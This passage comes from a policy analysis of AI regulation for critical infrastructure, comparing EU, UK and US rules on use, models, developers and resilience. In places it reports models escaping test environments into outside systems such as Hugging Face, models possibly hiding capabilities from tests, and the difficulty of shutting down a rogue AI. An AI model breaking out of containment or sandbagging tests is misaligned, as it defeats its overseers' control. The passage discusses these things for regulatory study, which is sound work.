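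A body responsible for several sectors could look for such links, much as financial authorities look for links between banks. It would need to know which organisations depend on which models. Asking thousands of deployers would be slow, so it would probably also want customer lists from developers and cloud companies.

### Whether duties on use can come in time

Rules on use can take effect before an accident. A regulator could require the electricity company to try the optimiser on two power stations, and to prove that staff can still plan by hand, before letting it control the rest. This would prevent harm, whereas a right to sue afterwards would at best compensate the victims and encourage others to be careful.

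Companies may adopt AI years before a rule on its use exists. By then they may depend on it so much that the regulator can only withdraw it safely by doing so slowly. This is part of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and the technology is hard to change once it is widely used. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying a rule to new uses immediately and giving existing ones time to comply.

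Rules on use also bind only organisations that a regulator can identify and that have something to lose. They would hardly deter a thief who has copied a model. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. In those cases, somebody has to act before the model is stolen or published.

### The case for acting earlier

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the most influential case for earlier rules in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They identified three problems with the most capable models:

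- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not detect them before release.
- Developers can't reliably prevent a released model from causing harm, because users keep finding ways round its safeguards.
- Models can spread quickly, through open publication, theft or imitation, to people whom no regulator can hold to account.

They proposed safety standards for developers, registration and reporting so that governments can follow what developers are building, and enforcement powers that might include licensing. The standards would include risk assessments and outside scrutiny before release, and monitoring afterwards.

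*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, calls on governments to act even earlier, by deciding which systems are too risky to build and requiring safety guarantees before development starts. It regards tests before release as necessary but insufficient. A model that passed its tests can become dangerous afterwards. Researchers have spent as little as $200 to remove a model's safeguards by training it on a few harmful examples. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. And a developer may discover that a model is too dangerous to release only after building it, when somebody could already steal it.

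Theft is the strongest of these reasons to regulate development, because only the developer can protect a model that nobody else has. The argument that some abilities emerge late is weaker. If some dangers appear only in use, that is a good reason to monitor use, and a government would know even less before training than before release. CFG also blames competition for Uber's fatal crash in 2018, because engineers had disabled an emergency brake that might have made the car look overcautious beside its rivals. But a rule on use could have forbidden this, since it was a decision about how to operate a car on public roads.

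### Harm during testing

In 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models, the models entered the computers of outside organisations, including Hugging Face. No deployer had put those models into use, so a duty on deployers would have applied to nobody unless the law counted testing as use.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the developers of the most capable models. But under Article 2(8), quoted in Apollo Research's summary of its legal analysis, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies, and asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

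*彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026) reports that a lawyer and an official gave Euronews different views on how the Act applies to testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, said the Act very clearly doesn't apply to development and testing. An unnamed European Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce it during testing, but said it could apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official's reason was that Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

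The Commission's public position is broader. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's statement that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, as the Act defines them, applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He said the Act is product law, built around the moment when somebody puts a product on the market.

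The two positions may be compatible for a model that the developer later sells, since a law can require the developer to have assessed the risks during development. They conflict most sharply over a model that the developer never releases. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report that incident under the Act, but that developers may not have to report similar ones in future.

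The inquiries have not settled the question. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic have each answered two sets of questions, as 黃 reports, and the Commission has not found either in breach. Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, which would get around the exemption.

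Exempting research makes sense for a university group that trains a small model to recognise birds, which shouldn't have to file a risk assessment before each experiment. The case for an exemption is much weaker when a company gives a capable model hacking tools and a target. Lawmakers could keep the general exemption and add a narrow duty for such tests, for instance to have an independent party confirm that the environment is sealed. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might restrict models' internet access until developers have fixed safety problems.

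Such duties would concern the setting, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but they would fall on the developer, who controls the setting during a test. The case therefore supports the claim that risk depends on context, but counts against the assumption that someone other than the developer controls that context.

### Models that never leave their developer

A developer can also put a model to work without releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a model or system available for use within the company that built it. This may be temporary, as with GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months before the public did. But a developer could keep a model to itself permanently and use it to write code, review security or help design its successor.

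When a developer uses its own model internally, it is also the deployer, so a rule on use could apply in principle. But the case for regulating deployment also assumes that a sector regulator knows the setting and that customers or the public can complain, and neither is true here. If the model helps to build the next one, its faults could also pass into a product before any outside deployer has seen them.

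The AI Act doesn't state whether it covers such use. Pistillo examines four possible routes through Article 2:

- The Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
- It applies to providers that place systems on the market, which might under some readings include making one available inside a company.
- It applies to deployers in the EU, and a developer with an office there might be one.
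- It applies when somebody uses a system's output in the EU, even if the system runs elsewhere.

A Californian developer might therefore come under the Act if its staff in Dublin use an unreleased coding agent, but might not if all its staff are in San Francisco. These routes concern AI systems, and Pistillo discusses the duties on general-purpose models separately.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The Act's preamble, which the AI Act Explorer reproduces, states that any other system remains covered even if people use it for research. A general coding agent that staff also use for accounts and customer service would therefore have trouble qualifying. A model that a company built only to improve its other models is more likely to qualify, although it is debatable whether such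 commercial work is "scientific".

Pistillo reconciles these provisions by drawing a line at the point when staff start to use a model. The Act would not cover research and testing before that point, but it would cover internal use afterwards, except for purely scientific systems. This reading is coherent, but no court has adopted it, and the line may be hard to find in practice because researchers often start using a promising model for their own work while they are still testing it. California's SB 53 is clearer because it requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

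### Duties on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to avoid such boundaries by regulating the company. Its duties would start once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a threshold, whatever it was building and whether or not it had released anything. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because their products change too fast for separate rules on each. The proposal would cover perhaps five to ten firms in the United States.

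Much of the case for regulating deployment is an objection to thresholds based on the amount of computing used to train a model. SB 1047 set one at 10^26 operations, and a later amendment added a minimum cost of $100 million. OpenAI released o1 in the same month that the bill was vetoed. The model reasons at length before it answers, and does better when it reasons for longer. That extra computing happens after training, so a training threshold doesn't count it. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming even though it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

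Even the training total is hard to define. Suppose a developer spends 0.95 × 10^26 operations on a successful training run and 0.1 × 10^26 on an earlier attempt that crashed. The model exceeds the threshold only if the crashed attempt counts. Developers also use models to write training data for other models, and it isn't obvious whether that computing should count.

A duty on the company could cover the tests of 2026 and internal use, provided lawmakers didn't add a research exemption. It could also cover matters unrelated to any particular model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose placing duties on companies but don't specify exactly what those duties should be.

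It also misses a good deal. A small company might adapt a downloadable model for hacking at little cost and stay far below any spending threshold. The forecaster's developer might be just as small, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say they aren't addressing systems that do one narrow job. A duty on the developer of a very capable model also wouldn't give the electricity company a larger reserve.

### Resilience

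A different answer is to make society better at withstanding failures, whoever causes them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want it to become central. They include making models behave well in the broad set of defences they favour. But because they expect very capable models to remain widely available, they don't want to rely mainly on that or on keeping models away from people who would misuse them.

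Examples of resilience include the electricity company's reserve, hospital generators, shops that take cash, and staff who can write a schedule by hand. These help against a bad forecast, a stolen model, a foreign developer's mistake or an ordinary storm. Unlike a duty to test for known dangers, they also work when nobody has identified the fault.

The main drawback is that defences outside the model impose "a great cost on the rest of society", as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2024, while developers keep the profits. They thought developers should morally bear some of that cost but saw no legal tool to make them do so. Resilience also limits harm more often than it prevents it. For example, a patient may die before a hospital's backup generator starts. Resilience isn't really an alternative to the other approaches, since a regulator will often have to order a company to pay for spare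 capacity it doesn't want.

### Which risks each approach reaches

| Risk | Rules on use | Rules on models | Rules on large developers | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sound model in a badly run service | Yes | No | No | Limits the damage |
| A flaw in one model that many deployers share | Partly, through fallbacks | Yes, if the rules cover that model | Yes, if the developer is large enough | Limits the damage |
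| A failure that crosses sectors | Only if regulators work together | Rarely | Rarely | Limits the damage |
| Harm during a developer's tests | No | Depends on when the duties start | Yes | Limits the damage |
| A model used only inside its developer | Only if the developer counts as a deployer | Depends on when the duties start | Yes | Helps little if nobody outside knows |
| Criminals with a stolen or downloaded model | No | Only before the model gets out | Only before the model gets out | Limits the damage |

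The entries for rules on models and companies assume that regulators can enforce them, which is uncertain when a developer is in another country.

The case for regulating use is strong for the failures in the table's first three rows, which include most of those described earlier in power grids, hospitals and public agencies. Robodebt, for example, needed a lawful method and someone with authority to stop it, and no rule on training AI would have provided either. The case is weak for the last three rows, where there is no separate deployer or the deployer is a criminal. People who worry mainly about accidents in public services can therefore reach different conclusions from people who worry mainly about the most capable models, even if they agree about the evidence.

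Lawmakers can combine the approaches, but they then have to divide the duties. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a principle from legal theory that assigns responsibility to the "least cost avoider", whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. Suppose 100 electricity companies use the forecaster, and it goes wrong in freezing fog. If each company spends £50,000 looking for the fault, they spend £5 million in total. The developer could find it for £500,000, so the duty to look should fall on the developer. Each company should be responsible for the size of its own reserve, because it knows its own grid and the developer would have to study all 100.

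The principle works less well when nobody foresaw the harm, or when the harm comes from how the parts fit together. The developer and the electricity company may then each assume that the other has tested the whole system. Srinivasan and colleagues found the same weakness in teams of AI agents, and the most reliable remedy included appointing a safety lead. A law that divides duties among developers, deployers and regulators also needs to assign someone that role.

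## Rules for deployment and what is known of their effects

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for organisations that use AI, but most of those that matter to a power grid don't apply yet. The heaviest duties, which cover "high-risk" uses, were due to start in August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has delayed these to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. The duties for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

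Without the delay, companies would have had to meet requirements before anyone had worked out the technical details. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The Commission also found that governments were late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules.

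Most of the evidence has to come from older rules with similar purposes in finance, electricity and transport, because nobody can measure the effects of duties that nobody has had to follow yet.

### Limits on use

The AI Act bans a few uses outright, none of them in infrastructure. For infrastructure, almost everything depends on whether a use counts as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) summarises draft guidelines on which the Commission consulted until June 2026. They set three conditions, and a system has to meet all of them:

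- Its intended use is as a "safety component", which directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm.
- It helps to run digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- A government has designated the deployer as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples on both sides of the line:

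| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Yes |
| Finding odd patterns in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Warning a grid control room of a likely outage | No |
| Forecasting electricity demand | No |
| Forecasting imbalances on the grid, with a person supervising | No |

The last example is the most surprising, because the Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could lead to poor dispatch and affect grid stability, yet finds no direct link between the system and the harm. The same reasoning exempts the electricity company's forecaster, even though managers cut the reserve because its forecasts were accurate. A definition that covered such indirect harm would also cover weather forecasts and many spreadsheets, so the Commission had some reason to choose a narrower one, but its definition leaves out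 failures in which every part works as designed.

The optimiser is harder to classify. The draft guidelines exclude systems that only reduce costs. Orrick notes that under the later, final text of the Omnibus, a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. An optimiser that adjusts power stations by itself would probably meet that test.

Even then, if the optimiser is on the EU market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only after somebody substantially modifies it. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. Lawyers could dispute whether changing the one setting that lets the optimiser act by itself counts as a substantial modification. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding systems that work, but it also covers the systems that deployers will depend on most by the time the duties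 start.

Pendleton and colleagues see a precedent in American utilities, which began connecting their equipment to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. In their December 2026 study, they therefore urge governments and companies to build in resilience now, while heavy investment in AI can cover the cost.

Advice on AI in infrastructure goes further than the law, and operators can legally ignore it. In December 2025 cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint principles for AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, and consider large language models almost certainly unsuitable for making those decisions. They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI, so that the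 AI needs no permanent connection into the network. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) likewise argues for "bounded autonomy", because AI that copes with ordinary uncertainty struggles with cascading failures and crises outside its training.

There is little evidence on how well limits on AI use can be enforced. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered as people found ways around the block. A limit on a few hundred licensed utilities should be much easier to enforce than one on a whole population, but nobody has studied such a case.

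### A duty to keep a fallback

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system, and to inform the developer and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. It does not require the deployer to have another way of running the service. An electricity company that has lost the staff who could write a schedule by hand would therefore have to choose between breaking the law and causing a blackout.

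A 2025 Montana law deals directly with AI that controls critical infrastructure. It requires the deployer to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency. The deployer may write the policy after deploying the system. A good policy would include a fallback, but the law requires only that the deployer have a policy.

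Rules for financial firms are stricter. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and insurers to have a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports an important function. British banks have to decide how long each important service can be down before the harm becomes intolerable, and since March 2025 they have had to be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions. Nine large British banks and building societies told Parliament that they had at least 803 hours of unplanned outages between January 2023 and February 2025. A later count made the same way would give some idea of whether the British rule helps, though banks have also changed their technology since then.

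A required fallback can pass its tests and still fail in an emergency. North American grids have to designate power stations that can start without outside electricity, and test them at least every three years. When extreme cold brought the Texas grid close to collapse in February 2021, most of its 28 designated units had an outage, lost output or failed to start at some point. The cold that threatened the grid had also impaired the units needed to restart it. A test on a mild day would not have revealed this problem, so a useful rule has to specify the conditions of the test as well as its frequency.

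RAND expects resilience to depend more on how organisations deploy models than on how developers build them, which supports putting this duty on deployers. Only deployers can carry it out, too, because the developer of the forecaster can't keep the electricity company's schedulers in practice.

### A duty to oversee

The AI Act splits responsibility for human oversight between the developer and the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer has to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the deployer has to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

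These duties cover most of the conditions for a successful intervention, but not the time it requires. The mention of authority is especially welcome because staff often lack it. For infrastructure, neither article sets a number of overseers or a limit on their response time. California's rules for driverless cars do set response times, which a regulator can check much more easily than competence. A stop button is also of limited use for an electricity grid because the grid has no safe state to stop in.

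In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine what it means for a law to name a psychological bias and divide responsibility for it unequally between developers and deployers. Developers must make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias. But awareness may do little to prevent it, since doctors who had taken a course on judging AI output still followed planted errors. The first paragraph of Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could take this to mean that a developer or deployer needs evidence that overseers catch errors, perhaps from tests with planted errors. On a weaker reading, a training certificate and a stop button would be enough.

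Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is generally not criminally liable for how an authorised car drives when it is driving itself. The company behind the system is responsible for its behaviour. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in 2027. The Act should make it harder to blame someone who had little control, but nobody yet knows whether it will make the cars safer.

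### Stopping a trading algorithm

Finance has the longest record of rules for stopping automated systems. EU firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their unfilled orders on every exchange at once, an ability the rules call "kill functionality". They must also have pre-trade controls, which block orders of implausible size or price before they reach an exchange.

A rule requiring controls doesn't guarantee that firms have working ones. American brokers have had to keep pre-trade controls since 2011, but in 2012 Knight Capital lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million for breaking the rule.

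On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Nordic share prices plunged for a few minutes. The trader had received a pop-up containing 711 warnings, but he could see only the first 18 lines and could dismiss it without scrolling down. British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million.

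A soft block requires the user to confirm an order, while a hard block rejects it. Citigroup had no hard block that would have rejected the whole order. European supervisors reviewed firms' controls after the crash, and their guidance now covers both kinds of block, according to the law firm Linklaters. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, issued the guidance in February because national supervisors had been applying the rules differently, including those on testing and buying algorithms from outside suppliers. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that the guidance, which also touches on AI, is not binding, although the rules it interprets are.

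The electricity company could also use a hard block. A simple program with no AI in it could reject any schedule that left less than 60 MW in reserve, even if the optimiser or a tired operator had approved it.

### Halting a whole market

A kill function stops one firm. Since 1988 American exchanges have also had rules for halting the entire market, and after the Flash Crash regulators tightened them and added short halts for individual shares. The results have varied a good deal:

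| Halt | Trigger | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US market, March 2020 | 15 minutes after a fall of 7% or 13%, the rest of the day after 20% | Four 15-minute halts in ten days, with orderly reopenings |
| Individual US shares and funds, 24 August 2015 | A price outside a moving band | Nearly 1,300 halts in one day, which made it hard to price funds that held the halted shares |
| Chinese market, January 2016 | 15 minutes after a move of 5%, the rest of the day after 7% | The market closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators suspended the rule |

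China's experience is the standard example of the "magnet effect". If traders expect a halt, those who want to sell hurry to sell before it comes, and their selling brings it closer. Only two percentage points separated the thresholds for the first and second halts, so traders who came back from the first had good reason to sell quickly. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and his colleagues, showed in a theoretical model that a circuit breaker can increase volatility as prices approach its threshold.

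A working group of American exchanges and trading firms studied the March 2020 halts, found no sign of a magnet effect, and concluded that the halts had worked as intended. That conclusion deserves some caution, because the group's members had helped to design the rules and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts. Still, the two experiences are consistent if the distance between thresholds matters. A regulator could copy the American design to halt AI agents buying electricity, but it would have to halt only the trading, since the power has to keep flowing.

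### When a government wants something stopped

California requires driverless cars to reach a "minimal risk condition" when something goes wrong, which usually means stopping somewhere out of the way. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her about 20 feet and making her injuries worse.

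The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The halt was fairly easy to order because the cars needed a permit, the state knew who operated them, and people had other ways to travel. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business at the end of 2024.

Stopping an AI system that runs in a data centre would be much harder. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if the US government concluded that a system had escaped its deployer's control and that its power had to be cut. It finds that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power both quickly and lawfully. Officials would first have to find the hardware. The data centre would probably have backup power, which kept such sites running in two recent events when they lost the grid. If the companies refused to act voluntarily, officials would realistically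 have to go to court. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

### Supervising shared suppliers

One bank has little influence over a cloud provider that serves thousands of others, so DORA lets EU financial authorities supervise the suppliers on which the sector depends most. In November 2025 they named the first 19, which include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. A supplier that declines to follow a recommendation has to explain why. As a last resort, regulators can order banks to stop using the supplier, but this threat is weak if the banks have no alternative.

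Britain's rules for "critical third parties" took effect in January 2025, but they bind only suppliers that the Treasury designates. A year later, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had designated none. The EU made its first designations a month after the Amazon outage of October 2025, so the outage did not test either regime. It may be years before anyone can tell whether supervised suppliers fail less often.

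In the United States, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2024), in *Cloud Reassurance*, called for policy to manage the country's dependence on a handful of cloud companies. They now regard several large outages as confirming the danger. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. Its criteria include that disruption would be debilitating and that existing frameworks do not adequately manage risks across the sector. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would lead, although other departments already have large roles in AI policy. Designation would mainly bring federal help and coordination. Pendleton and colleagues add that AI and other infrastructure depend on each other, because AI needs power,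 water and telecommunications. If a power grid relies on AI that in turn relies on the grid, a regulator responsible for only one of them would see only part of the risk.

Three American states regulate another group of suppliers, the developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest of them to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. An Illinois law takes effect at the same time and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. In California and New York, most of these duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

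None of the three laws covers a small firm that makes demand forecasters. The laws should help a hospital that builds on a leading model, because it can at least read what the developer has promised to test. The European duties on use do apply to the hospital, but it learns little about the model from them.

### Two European laws on platforms and models

A supplier can also fall under two laws that each cover part of a risk. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks, such as illegal content and harm to elections. Hacker and colleagues compare it with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. The DSA deals with harm that spreads among a platform's users, and the AI Act with harm that spreads from a model into the products companies build on it.

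A chatbot built into a search engine can harm many people quickly, even if the model and the search engine each seem acceptable on their own. Suppose the model gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 answers about generators. Its developer might consider that rate acceptable, and the search company might find nothing wrong with how its engine ranks pages. But if two million people ask about generators during a blackout, about 200 of them would get dangerous advice within hours.

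The AI Act's preamble presumes that a large platform that meets its DSA duties has also met the corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless significant new risks emerge. Hacker and colleagues argue that this can work only if somebody assesses the model and the platform together. They also find that the voluntary code for developers of advanced models concentrates on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It gives much less attention to discrimination and false information on a large scale. According to Orrick, the Omnibus has since given the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of AI systems inside the largest platforms. This makes it clearer who is responsible, but the office will still have to look for risks that arise from the model and the platform in combination.

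### Incident reports

Incident reports are supposed to let other users of a system learn from one user's failure. Under the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately tell the developer, and then the authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the developer generally has 15 days from learning of the incident to report it, but only ten if somebody has died and two if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. The developer must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

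Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires a disruption of infrastructure to be both serious and "irreversible". Most blackouts end within a day, so unless "irreversible" has an unusual meaning here, they would count only through their other effects, such as a death or serious damage to property.

Infrastructure companies may be exempt from most of this duty. According to Latham & Watkins, the Commission proposes that where a sector already has equivalent reporting rules, as energy does under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS 2, companies should report only violations of fundamental rights under the AI Act. This would save a company from reporting one event twice, but the energy authority might then record a power failure without the AI authority learning that eleven other companies use the same forecaster.

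In the United States, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours. These laws concern extreme events, such as a developer losing control of a model and somebody being hurt, so officials would learn little from the reports about ordinary failures in hospitals and power grids.

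In older reporting systems, people failed to report much of what happened. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often hadn't recognised the missed events as ones they should report. Companies can also withhold information. After the accident in San Francisco, Cruise gave federal regulators reports that left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and it later paid penalties for the omission. The cars' video contradicted the reports, which is a good reason to require companies to keep records as well as describe what happened. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a system's logs for at least six months.

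In American aviation, pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and in many cases avoid a penalty. They file about 100,000 reports a year. Researchers can't easily separate the effect of those reports from the other changes that have made flying safer, but the number is good evidence that people will report errors if doing so won't end their careers.

### A blackout that crosses two sectors

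Suppose a mobile phone company lets the electricity company draw on the batteries at its masts when power is short. The batteries can run the masts for four hours when fully charged. The energy regulator counts them towards the electricity reserve, and the telecoms regulator counts the same batteries as backup for the phone network. One evening, the optimiser controlling the batteries has used three-quarters of their charge when a line fails and a district loses power for 140 minutes. The masts there stop after an hour. For the remaining 80 minutes, repair crews can't call the control room and residents can't call an ambulance.

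Here is how the rules would apply if the electricity company operated in the place that each one covers:

| Rule | Status | What it would do here |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act's high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 | Nothing for the forecaster, and oversight duties for the optimiser if it counts as a safety component |
| AI Act's incident reports | Binding from December 2027 | Perhaps nothing, because of the sector's own reporting rules |
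| California, New York and Illinois laws | Binding now in California, from January 2027 in the others | Nothing, since the developer is small |
| Montana's law | Binding | Require a risk policy, which might overlook the batteries |
| DORA and Britain's supplier rules | Binding, for finance only | Nothing |
| Guidance of December 2025 | Advice | Encourage the company to keep people in charge of safety decisions |

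The most useful European rule is in the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, though it doesn't mention AI. It requires entities that governments designate as critical to assess how far they depend on other sectors and how far other sectors depend on them. An electricity company would quickly find the problem if it asked how long the phones would work after it had used the phone network's batteries. The phone company has no matching duty under the directive, which leaves digital infrastructure largely to NIS 2. Governments had until July 2026 to name their critical entities, and each entity then has nine months to make its first assessment, so it is too early to judge the results.

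A written assessment could miss the phone masts' batteries if neither company asked about them. The two regulators could order a joint exercise in which the electricity company draws on the batteries as it would when electricity is short, and the phone company then runs a few masts without mains power. The exercise would take an evening, but neither regulator currently has to organise it.

### What the rules cost

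When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. A supporting study found that a developer without a quality management system might have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A large company could easily afford that, but the expense could drive a five-person firm out of the market and leave deployers more dependent on the few remaining suppliers.

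The Commission estimated that human oversight would cost a deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year. This looks low for anything that runs day and night. Staffing one control-room position around the clock takes about five people, or €300,000 a year if each costs €60,000. A company that budgets €8,000 is probably planning for someone to check the system briefly between other tasks.

Rules that delay the use of AI can harm patients. In Sweden's breast-screening trial, radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than those without it. At that rate, if a country screens a million women a year and a rule postpones the AI by a year, radiologists will find about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening. Doctors would find many of them later, and some might never have caused harm, but for other women the delay would matter a great deal. A rule that let hospitals start using AI at once with two radiologists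 reading every scan, and drop the second only when their own results supported it, would keep most of the benefit but postpone the saving in radiologists' time.

The electricity company's loss is mainly financial. Suppose the high-risk duties cost it £300,000 and delay the optimiser by six months, in which it would have saved £2 million. If a serious failure costs £50 million, the duties pay for themselves only if they cut the chance of one over the optimiser's lifetime by at least 4.6 percentage points, for example from 10% to 5.4%. The company could not tell from its own history whether the duties had cut the risk by that much, because it would probably see no serious failure either way. A regulator might find out by comparing near misses across a hundred companies, if the companies report them.
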